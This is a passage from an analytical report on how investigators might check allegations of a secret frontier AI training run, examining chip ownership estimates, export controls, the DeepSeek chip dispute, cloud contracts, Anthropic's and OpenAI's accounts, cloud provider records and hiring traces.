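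Export licenses will soon cover more of this trade. According to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), a rule announced on November 16 requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

All of these investigations look for chips in places where American law forbids them or where the government fears that buyers will pass them on. This approach is little help against a large American developer, which can lawfully receive as many chips as it can pay for. Another delivery to the United States is also unremarkable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone there since 2022.

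### Estimating who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each buyer owns by dividing total sales among buyers. Most sellers don't disclose how many AI chips they sell, so for Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI uses reported revenue to estimate how many chips of each type were sold.

The next step is to divide Nvidia's sales among its customers. Nvidia has said that its four or five biggest customers provide about half of its data center revenue, and analysts have estimated each company's purchases. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

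Epoch AI then checked these shares against the companies' reported spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta had still accounted for 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen. Epoch AI thought this unlikely in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI, so it raised Meta's share to about 13 percent.

A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because the biggest buyers pay less for each one. If these buyers have a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar buys them

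(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as it would at the average price. With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10 percent, the result is 1.03 to 1.06, so the researchers increase the big buyers' chip counts by that much.

The researchers estimate some owners' chips separately. They put xAI's total at about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the estimated capacity of its Memphis-area data centers. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialize in AI, told investors it had 250,000 chips at the end of 2024 but published only its power capacity for 2025. They estimate from that capacity that it owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including some not yet installed. They calculated that its working chips should have earned $4.93 billion that year at typical rental prices. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion, so the estimate is probably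 about right.

Ownership doesn't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of theirs, and Epoch AI's ownership figures assign rented chips to the cloud company. If an insider accuses Anthropic of a secret training run, delivery records will mostly show chips going to Amazon and Google. Nvidia did say in its annual report for the year ending January 2026 that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" had generated a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

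### How large a cluster could the unassigned chips form?

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's ownership estimates to ask how many chips might be in hidden data centers. Of the 20.2 million chips in their count, 15.7 million had a named owner, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

The figures described as chip counts are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents and estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of them, or about 14.3 million. Adding xAI and CoreWeave gives 15.7 million, which exactly matches the number of chips described as having a named owner.

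The total has since grown quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total has grown at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If ownership shares haven't changed, the smaller and unknown owners will then have more than 8 million. This is only a rough extrapolation, but other evidence also points to fast growth. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that shipments of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to a tenth of all the AI chip capacity sold by the end of 2025.

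The Chinese figure also needs correcting because it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips. Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from Nvidia's largest customers, so they would have to come out of the 3.36 million listed under other owners. Between about a tenth and a half of that group may therefore be in China.

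Koopmanschap and Barten reason that investigators could probably trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for at the time. They treat this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very high, since a cluster of a million H100-equivalents could complete the example run in about a day and a half.

A hidden cluster would almost certainly be smaller than this limit, because its owner would have to gather every unassigned chip in one place to reach it. Most of those chips probably belong to dozens of small cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, ordinary businesses and research laboratories. But the sales figures can't show how much smaller the largest hidden cluster is.

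The count of traced chips is also uncertain because Epoch AI assigns them by estimated shares of revenue. It estimates that Oracle's 7 to 8 percent of Nvidia's AI chips came to just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2025. One percentage point therefore equals about 67,000 H100-equivalents, two-thirds of the cluster in the example run, and Epoch AI used its judgment to adjust several companies' shares by one or two points. In its separate model of Google's chips, one revision raised the estimated computing capacity by 36 percent, although the number of chips rose by only about 5 percent.

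Even a perfect count of chips would reveal little about whether a large developer was using them for an undeclared training run, because those chips would be among the 15.7 million that researchers have already traced.

### Do deliveries show what the chips are for?

An invoice for 100,000 GB200s doesn't show whether the buyer will use them for training or inference, though the buyer's business sometimes offers a clue. Tesla disclosed that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents of AI training capacity in September 2025. The claim is believable partly because Tesla's main AI product is self-driving software, which mostly runs on separate hardware inside its cars. A company that sells a chatbot can use the same chips to train models and to serve users.

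Some chips are better suited to inference than to training. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the American government tightened its export rules. It performs only about 15 percent as many eight-bit operations a second as an H100, but it reads from memory slightly faster. Memory speed matters a lot in inference because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each piece of text it produces. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* therefore compares chips on their memory and connections to other chips as well as on arithmetic.

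An order for 100,000 H20s would be some evidence against a large secret pretraining run. At 40 percent utilization, the chips would take about 97 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, compared with 15 days for the same number of H100s. The order would be little evidence against secret reinforcement learning, which is largely inference, and a company planning a big post-training run might want H20s.

Orders for networking equipment seem a more promising clue. A large pretraining run needs very fast connections among thousands of racks, while for inference a single rack can often hold a complete copy of a model. Many people who design AI agreements seem to think this difference matters. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed would limit how quickly chips can communicate.

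Inference, like training, can need fast links between machines. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it used groups of at least 320 chips, spread across 40 servers, to generate answers with its V3 model. An order for networking equipment that would connect a few hundred chips at a time is therefore consistent with inference. An order that would connect 100,000 chips at full speed is much better evidence that the buyer wants to be able to train large models, though a leading developer would openly say that it wants this.

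Outsiders can rarely see orders for networking equipment. Nvidia's public accounts don't show how much each customer bought, and Epoch AI assumes that the largest customers buy it in proportion to their chips. If an investigator did get a site's equipment list, slow connections would be more informative than fast ones, because slow connections would make a large pretraining run there very difficult. That inference is becoming weaker because newer training methods need less communication between chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten warn.

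### Why a delivery can't date a run

Epoch AI assumes that chips start operating between 1.5 and 6 months after Nvidia records their sale, with a median of about 3 months. If Nvidia recorded a sale on January 1, the chips might start operating at any time from mid-February to the end of June. That period is at least nine times as long as the example run.

The delay depends on how long the server maker takes to assemble the machines and whether the data center has enough power for them. It can also change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave's median delay fell from a full quarter in early 2025 to about five weeks by the end of the year. CoreWeave had become faster at installing chips, and leaving billions of dollars' worth of them idle is expensive.

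Even an exact installation date would give only the earliest time the chips could have been used in a run, since owners normally keep chips for years. That can still be enough to refute an allegation. Nvidia first recorded substantial sales of its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, in the last quarter of 2024, and CoreWeave made them generally available to customers in February 2025. An insider who claimed that a company had trained a model on 50,000 Blackwells in the summer of 2024 would be wrong about either the chips or the date.

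News reports of orders also need checking. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for the Stargate site in Abilene. Epoch AI notes that these chips typically cost less than $50,000 each, including racks and networking, which would make the total about $20 billion. The higher figure may include other equipment or a later expansion. By April 2026 Oracle had not finished installing the 400,000 chips.

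### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

A long public argument about DeepSeek's chips began with the company's technical report on V3, published in December 2024. DeepSeek said it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if every chip ran continuously, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said this covered only the official training run, not its earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the cost of building the company's AI.

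Outsiders can check whether the figures are consistent. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights the model uses for each token, or piece of a word, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, and DeepSeek said it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the example run. DeepSeek attributed 2.664 million of its chip-hours to pretraining, so each chip must have averaged about 343 trillion operations a second. That is 17 percent of an H800's eight-bit peak, so 2,048 chips could easily have done the work. Anyone can confirm the model's size because DeepSeek published its weights, but the amount of training data is the company's own claim.

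In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis also published a figure of about 50,000, but for all chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. It estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. If the other 30,000 were H20s, the whole stock was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, about half the number Wang gave. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion.

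These estimates don't contradict DeepSeek's account of V3, although some commentators treated them as proof that it had lied. A company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one run. The rest could serve customers or run the experiments that DeepSeek said it had left out of its figure. Even a correct estimate of the stock wouldn't show whether DeepSeek had carried out another, undisclosed run on the remaining 48,000. The estimates were public, but outsiders couldn't check most of the information behind them.

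DeepSeek later gave an even smaller figure for one piece of post-training. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, it reported that turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 had cost $294,000, using 512 H800s. Those were about 1 percent of the chips SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had, so nobody could have found the run by counting deliveries, even though R1 was the model that made the company famous. DeepSeek also acknowledged owning A100s, an older Nvidia chip, which it had used for preparatory work.

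American officials have mainly focused on whether DeepSeek obtained its chips legally. In June 2025 a senior official told Reuters that the company had access to large volumes of H100s, which Nvidia may not sell to China, and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 another senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which are also banned from China, but wouldn't explain how the government knew. Neither official published any evidence.

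The best public evidence came from model weights that Chinese companies had published. A model's weights start as random-looking numbers that a program generates before training, and the finished weights still contain traces of them. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026), Will DePue recovered these traces and searched for the type of chip that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek and three other companies matched Blackwell chips, while the same companies' earlier models matched Hopper chips. He confirmed the result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by reproducing the match on actual Blackwells.

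This test is much stronger evidence than an anonymous official's statement, because other researchers can download the weights and repeat it. DePue accepts that it shows which chips created the starting weights but doesn't prove that Blackwells did the training. A developer could in principle create the starting weights on a few Blackwells and train the model on other chips, although that would be odd. The test also doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek used. It can't help with an allegation about a secret model, because outsiders would have no weights to examine.

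A match with Blackwells also doesn't show that anybody smuggled them into China, because in early 2026 American rules still allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that Chinese companies may also have bought the chips through subsidiaries abroad. The American government issued guidance in June to close that gap, and the November licensing rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from remotely using data centers in third countries.

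An American interagency panel has approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a license before selling it American technology. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that the administration had delayed the listing to avoid friction with Beijing. Good public evidence now shows that DeepSeek has used Blackwells, but we don't know how many or whether it owned or rented them.

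## What do cloud contracts and company accounts reveal?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so records of chip ownership and building permits mostly name other companies. Contracts and accounts are the main evidence for the second of the four claims, that either company uses a particular site. They also allow a rough estimate of how many chips the company rents in total, but they don't show how it uses them.

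### Owners and tenants

Colossus 1, the Memphis site with the disputed gas turbines, shows why the tenant's identity matters. In April 2025, anyone photographing the turbines could fairly assume that they powered xAI's own work. In May 2026, SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, which could finish the example run of 10^26 FLOP in about five days. Aerial photographs wouldn't have shown the change of tenant, and anyone who accused xAI of secretly training a model there that summer would probably have named the wrong company.

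How Colossus 2 is divided among users is less clear, even though the deals are public. SpaceX's own AI lab uses part of the Colossus campus, and Google and the startup Reflection AI have also agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX. Epoch AI says only that Anthropic is "possibly" using part of Colossus 2.

Project Rainier in Indiana is a better case for an investigator because good evidence suggests it has a single tenant. News organizations and analysts widely report that Amazon built the campus for Anthropic, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is its only or main user. At the end of 2025 it contained about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. That was about two-fifths of Anthropic's estimated fleet. It was also about half of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips Amazon said it had installed by early 2026, which fits with Anthropic being by far the largest outside customer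 for them.

Amazon has another large site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At least one industry analyst says Anthropic uses this one too, but Epoch AI is less sure that Anthropic is the only tenant. The capacity in doubt at this one site is twice that of the 100,000-chip cluster in the example run.

### Estimating OpenAI's fleet from power and from spending

Epoch AI has estimated OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 in two ways, and the results are close.

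The power estimate starts from OpenAI's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. The researchers think this means IT power, but they allow a 10% chance that it includes cooling and other overhead, in which case the fleet might be only just over 1 million H100-equivalents. They also allow for rounding and for the figure being slightly too low. Their central estimate of IT power is 1.95 gigawatts.

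The amount of computing this power could support depends on which chips used it. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1,210 H100s, so 1,950 megawatts could run between 1.3 million and 2.4 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so chips it started renting in 2023 should still be in use. The researchers assume that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling a few months before. This gives about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.74 million in total.

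The spending estimate uses reports that OpenAI paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because the fleet grew throughout the year, the researchers need the rate of spending at the end of December, not the annual total. A simplified version of their calculation shows how this works. If spending grew at a steady rate, it would have reached about $24.4 billion a year by then. The number of chips is

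H100-equivalents = yearly rate of spending / (price per H100-equivalent hour × 8,760 hours).

At an assumed price of $1.70 an hour, the result is 1.64 million H100-equivalents, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. At $1.50, it is 1.86 million. The difference of about 220,000 is more than twice the size of the cluster in the example run.

The agreement is also partly luck. For the end of 2024, the power method gives 384,000 H100-equivalents and the spending method gives 506,000. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI directly stated its capacity at the end of each year, whereas annual spending must be converted into a rate on a particular date.

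Neither method is likely to include the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers. Including them might raise the total by up to a quarter. Leaving them out seems right when checking an allegation, because OpenAI may not be able to move them to research.

### Why the two methods disagree about Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing. Its power capacity at the end of the year was about 1.4 gigawatts, according to a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. Compared with OpenAI, Anthropic had about three-quarters of the power but less than half of the spending:

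| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending in 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% |
| Power at the end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 74% |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the fleet (H100-equivalents) | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |

Epoch AI offers four possible explanations: that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, that it pays less for its chips, that its chips use more power for the same computing, and that the companies' accounts or power figures measure different things.

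Late growth probably explains only a little. Anthropic would have had to spend about $4.5 billion a quarter to reach three-quarters of OpenAI's rate at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending in the first quarter of 2026 at around $3 billion, still only about half of OpenAI's year-end rate.

Cheaper chips could account for most of the rest. At $3 billion a quarter, Anthropic would be paying about a third less per gigawatt than OpenAI. Trainium2 chips probably made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, and the company also rents Google's own chips. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the newest Google chips cost 44 percent less to own and run than GB200s with similar peak speed. Some of that saving presumably reaches customers.

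Power efficiency matters less. By Epoch AI's central figures, Anthropic got about 865 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, only 3 percent fewer than OpenAI.

Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to offer Claude to their own customers. These chips provided roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing in 2025. OpenAI doesn't pay for the chips Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models. Adjusting for this known accounting difference would make the puzzle worse, because Anthropic's share of the spending would fall below 42 percent.

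The power figure could also be wrong, since it comes from a competitor. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that OpenAI was telling investors in April 2026 that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic. This would give OpenAI a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, but if the true figure is higher than 1.4 gigawatts, the gap is even wider.

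An investigator who had only Anthropic's bills would have underestimated its fleet. Assuming steady growth and prices of $1.30 to $1.60 an hour, the bills imply 770,000 to 940,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with 1.19 million from the power figure. The difference is two to four times the size of the example cluster.

### What public filings contain

Until late 2026, most of what outsiders knew about Anthropic's spending came from leaks and press reports. On October 26, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. A week later it filed an amended version with results for July to September.

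Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure" expense for the first half of the year was nearly four times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company disclosed that it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing rented under short-term commitments. The new quarterly figures are unaudited, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

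The filing also shows that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on future computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays only as the providers deliver it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million that the company spent on property and equipment in the first half of the year with the $321.4 billion of leases it had signed that hadn't yet started. Other companies own nearly all the computing infrastructure that Anthropic uses, and will for some time.

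These figures are good evidence of who supplies Anthropic and roughly how much capacity it will receive, but they don't show what the capacity is for. The companies' announcements are no more specific. Axios reports that the April deal with Amazon, for up to 5 gigawatts over ten years, is meant for both training and running Claude.

In a new passage on risks in its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it may soon meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. It bases this view partly on its expectations for future models. A reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic expects a large advance, but the passage doesn't reveal whether the company has started training such a model.

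Suppliers' filings can help identify a tenant. American companies often disclose when a single customer provides more than a tenth of their revenue, usually without naming it. CoreWeave's top two customers accounted for 45 and 20 percent of its $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. No other customer exceeded 10 percent, so Meta was spending at most $800 million a year with CoreWeave at the time. Meta had signed a contract worth about $2.3 billion a year, so the researchers could tell that it was using no more than about a third of the capacity it had ordered.

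The same threshold could hide a smaller customer. Ten percent of CoreWeave's quarterly revenue is $200 million, and the example run would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. A customer could therefore have paid for three such runs in that quarter without appearing in the filing, even anonymously.

Nvidia refers to an unnamed "AI research and deployment company", very likely OpenAI, but Epoch AI can't tell from the wording whether that company's cloud purchases contributed more than 10 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Even with an exact percentage, outsiders would know how much of Nvidia's business depended on OpenAI, but not which sites OpenAI used.

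SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus shows how accounting categories can obscure a company's cloud use. It reported that the cost of "infrastructure and cloud computing" in SpaceX's AI business rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025. That category combines the cost of rented chips with the cost of networks and buildings that SpaceX owns. After allowing for the overlap, Epoch AI guessed that xAI was spending $1 billion to $2 billion a year on rented computing. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, this would pay for 57,000 to 114,000 of them running all year.

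The most detailed OpenAI accounts to reach the public came from a leak. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited 2025 statement and that the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI's costs totaled $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft. Such a leak is strong evidence of which provider matters most, but it gives only a total for the year.

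Investigators should be careful about treating a gap in a filing as concealment. When Anthropic's first public prospectus left out its third-quarter results, some commentators claimed that the company was hiding them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that 26 days was too little time to prepare full accounts and predicted that the next amendment would include them, which it did five days later.

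### Could the accounts expose a training run?

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the example run cost $50 million, it would be half a percent of that. The other public totals are not much more revealing:

| Total | Amount | Share taken by a $50 million run |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | 0.5% |
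| Anthropic's short-term computing, same quarter | $5.0 billion | 1% |
| Increase in Anthropic's spending from the second quarter to the third | About $4 billion | 1.3% |
| OpenAI's probable payments to CoreWeave, first quarter of 2026 | About $400 million | 12.5% |

The run stands out only in the last row, and outsiders know that figure because CoreWeave had to disclose its dependence on a few customers. The figure also covers three months, whereas the run would take about two weeks.

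The example run might have cost more than $50 million, because prices rose in 2026. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, starting in October, for 110,000 chips that Epoch AI treats as equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, roughly three times the long-term price in 2025. At that price, the run would cost $158 million, still only 1.6 percent of Anthropic's spending for the quarter.

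Higher prices also mean that the same money buys fewer chips. The earlier estimate of about 3 million H100-equivalents for Anthropic's fleet assumed a price of $1.50 an hour. If the $5 billion of short-term computing cost $4.50 an hour instead, the total would be about 2 million, and the example cluster would be 5 percent of the fleet rather than 3 percent. Anthropic confirmed that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" but did not give a price.

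A more basic problem is that a secret run may not change the bill. Anthropic owes its minimum payments whether its chips are training a model, serving customers or sitting idle. If managers took 100,000 chips from other research for two weeks, the company would pay its providers the same amount as before. Other teams would lose the chance to run some experiments, but that loss wouldn't appear in the accounts.

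Renting extra chips for the run would change the company's accounts. Suppose an insider said that Anthropic had done this in August 2026. The company's filing would be consistent with this claim, since Anthropic did rent a lot of computing at short notice that quarter. But customer demand could also explain the rentals. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew about 47 percent over the same three months, so Anthropic needed more chips just to serve its customers.

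A secret training run would be somewhat easier to detect if companies reported research costs separately from the cost of serving customers. Outsiders currently piece this split together from leaks and estimates. Epoch AI has been able to publish a spending breakdown for only three AI companies, and it relied on press reports for Anthropic. If two-thirds of Anthropic's third-quarter total went to research, roughly as in the first half of the year, the company would have reported research costs of about $6.7 billion. The example run would be 0.7 percent of that figure, compared with 0.5 percent of the total.

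Alphabet, Google's parent company, already reports a figure close to research spending, called "Alphabet-level activities", which it says mainly reflects shared AI research and development. The total was $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.76 billion in 2025. But it includes salaries, data, legal costs and philanthropy, and Epoch AI concluded only that it "weakly suggests" that Google DeepMind used on the order of 1 million H100-equivalents for research. Google probably pays less than $1 per H100-equivalent hour because it designs its own chips and needs no outside cloud company. At that price, the example run would cost less than $35 million, or about 0.2 percent of the 2025 total.

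A research line in the accounts would be more useful for detecting a much larger run. The next major pretraining run that Nesov expects from Anthropic would cost about $1.6 billion at $1.50 an hour, nearly a quarter of the $6.7 billion. But Anthropic's total compute spending rose by more than twice the run's cost between the second and third quarters, so an outsider who saw research costs jump by $1.6 billion could easily attribute it to ordinary growth. Outsiders could identify the run from the accounts only if the company reported final training runs separately from experiments.

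Accounts are more revealing for a small developer. In 2024 xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. At $2 an hour each, these chips would cost about $350 million a year. Epoch AI thinks xAI's entire cloud spending was between $300 million and $1 billion a year, so this cluster would have made up at least a third of the bill. A second, secret cluster of the same size would have been hard to hide from anyone who saw the accounts.

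### What the cloud provider can see

Apart from the AI company itself, the cloud provider is in the best position to know whether a run took place. It operates the data center, knows who is paying, and keeps technical records that no satellite or utility meter can supply. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, draw on earlier research to describe what these records contain:

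- **Reservations.** The provider knows how many chips of which type a customer has booked, and for how long.
- **Network traffic.** It measures how much data passes between machines, and how much enters and leaves the data center.
- **Energy use.** It monitors how much electricity the equipment draws.
- **Chip activity.** Some providers also record how busy the processors and their memory are.

Providers don't collect the customer's code or training data, because this would violate the customer's privacy.

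Network traffic is probably the most useful of these records. Chips that serve customers constantly receive requests from outside and send answers back. In pretraining, tens of thousands of chips exchange large amounts of data with each other while little goes in or out. A provider that saw this pattern across 100,000 chips for two weeks would have strong evidence of a large training run and of its dates and approximate size.

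Traffic records might even help the provider detect reinforcement learning, which uses electricity in much the same way as inference. The model's attempts stay inside the company, so the chips would be busy without the usual flow of requests from users and answers back to them. But large internal evaluations and generating training data would look similar, so the provider couldn't be sure.

Reservation records are less helpful for the biggest customers. If a small company books 1,000 chips for a month, the booking shows when its job could have started and ended. Anthropic rents whole data centers, and SemiAnalysis describes five-year contracts as typical in the industry. Such a contract would begin long before a two-week run and continue long after it, so the provider would have to work out the run's length from its own traffic and energy records, if it had kept them in enough detail.

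Even complete records wouldn't show which model was trained. A provider could confirm that Anthropic ran a large training job in August, but not whether it was the secret run, an announced one or a failed experiment. Its records could more easily disprove an allegation than confirm one. If an insider said that the run used 100,000 chips at Project Rainier in August, and Amazon's records showed no group of chips close to that size training together that month, the insider would be wrong about the place, the date or the size.

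An investigator would need records from every provider to rule out the run. By 2026 Anthropic was renting from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX, and each provider can see only its own sites. Seferis and Fist argue that recognizing one large job split among several accounts or providers is probably feasible if the providers identify their customers and share records.

Providers also have their own interests. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more, so it could lose a great deal if an accusation against Anthropic proved true. Google and SpaceX compete with Anthropic in AI, which might make them more willing to talk, but they also earn a lot from its business. Contracts and privacy law limit what any of these companies may disclose.

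This source of evidence exists only while the developer rents its computing. Google and Meta mostly use their own chips, so for most of their work there is no outside provider to ask. Anthropic may also come to rent less. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company plans to set up its own data centers, and Nolan adds that it intends this dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, to replace its expensive short-term computing. If Anthropic operates the machines in these data centers itself, its landlords will still know the size of the buildings and perhaps how much electricity they use, but probably not how the chips communicate.

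## Do hiring and staff movements say anything useful?

A company can rent its chips and hide the cost of a training run in a much larger bill, but it still needs people to prepare the run and keep it going. Hiring and employing them sometimes leaves public traces, such as job advertisements, professional profiles, visa filings and court records. These traces rarely show that a particular run took place. They are more useful for finding an unknown site or someone who worked there.

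### Builders, researchers and contractors

People who build and operate data centers work on site, so advertisements for these jobs normally name a town. If an advertisement lists experience with liquid cooling or with networks that link thousands of chips, the site will probably hold AI hardware rather than ordinary servers. Construction managers often list past projects on their profiles. In the United States, an unpaid subcontractor can also file a mechanic's lien, a claim against the property that identifies the land and usually its owner. Together these records can show where a site is and roughly when it opened, but not what its chips are computing, because a technician replaces a failed chip the same way whether it was training a model or serving customers.

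American employers who want to hire a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa must first file a labor condition application. The Department of Labor publishes the job title, wage, workplace address and intended dates of employment, but not the worker's name. For a researcher, the address is usually an office, and the researchers and engineers who run training can work a thousand miles from the chips. An employer can file six months before the job starts, and one application can cover three years of work, so the dates do little to identify a run that lasted two weeks. A staff profile or job advertisement that mentions pretraining is good evidence that the company trains models, but a frontier developer already says that openly.

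Some companies also name the people who worked on a model when they release it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists the number of people named for six models, from 168 for Kimi K2, a Chinese model, to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. An investigator can use these lists of names to find people to approach, but a secret model has no such list.

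Contractors who supply data or training tasks may reveal the most about a training run's purpose. AI companies often pay outside firms to write problems and scoring rules for reinforcement learning, and those firms advertise for programmers, doctors or lawyers. A sudden demand for people who can write and grade chemistry problems suggests some developer wants a model to improve at chemistry. But the advertisement often leaves out the customer's name, and the contractors may not know it. The customer may also want the problems to test a finished model, or may not use them for months.

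Court records can be more specific than any of these. A legal complaint over a dismissal or stolen trade secrets may name a project, the people on it and the months they worked on it. But such records exist only if someone sues, and judges often let companies keep the technical details confidential.

### A secret run may need no new staff

If managers divert 100,000 chips at a known campus from other research for a two-week secret training run, the company already has the technicians who look after those chips and the engineers who know how to train a model on them. It has no reason to advertise jobs, and the people it assigns to the project can keep the same employer, job title and office, so their public profiles need not change.

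A burst of hiring around the alleged date is weak evidence too, because large AI companies hire all the time. If a company advertises 20 model-training jobs a month, an investigator would expect to find about nine advertisements in any two-week period, with or without a secret run. New employees also need time to arrive and learn the company's systems, so someone hired during a short run would probably contribute to a later one.

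Departures are no easier to interpret. Several senior researchers might leave a company because they object to a secret project, but they might equally want better pay or to start their own company. Departures are mainly useful to an investigator because former employees can sometimes talk more freely, although confidentiality agreements may still bind them.

An undeclared site needs workers to build it, install the servers and repair them at night, and the company can't draw them all from its existing sites without leaving those short of staff. If an unfamiliar company advertised for 30 technicians with experience of liquid-cooled AI servers, for jobs in a county with no known data center, that would be a very good reason to look at satellite images of the county. But the company could hire through a recruitment agency or describe the jobs vaguely, so finding no such advertisements would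 count only slightly against the allegation.

Smaller facilities also leave fewer traces in hiring and staff movements because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, they employ fewer people and have a lower public profile. If the company rents capacity through a cloud provider, the technicians work for the provider, and job advertisements in the provider's name do not help identify the tenant.

### Fewer people, fewer witnesses

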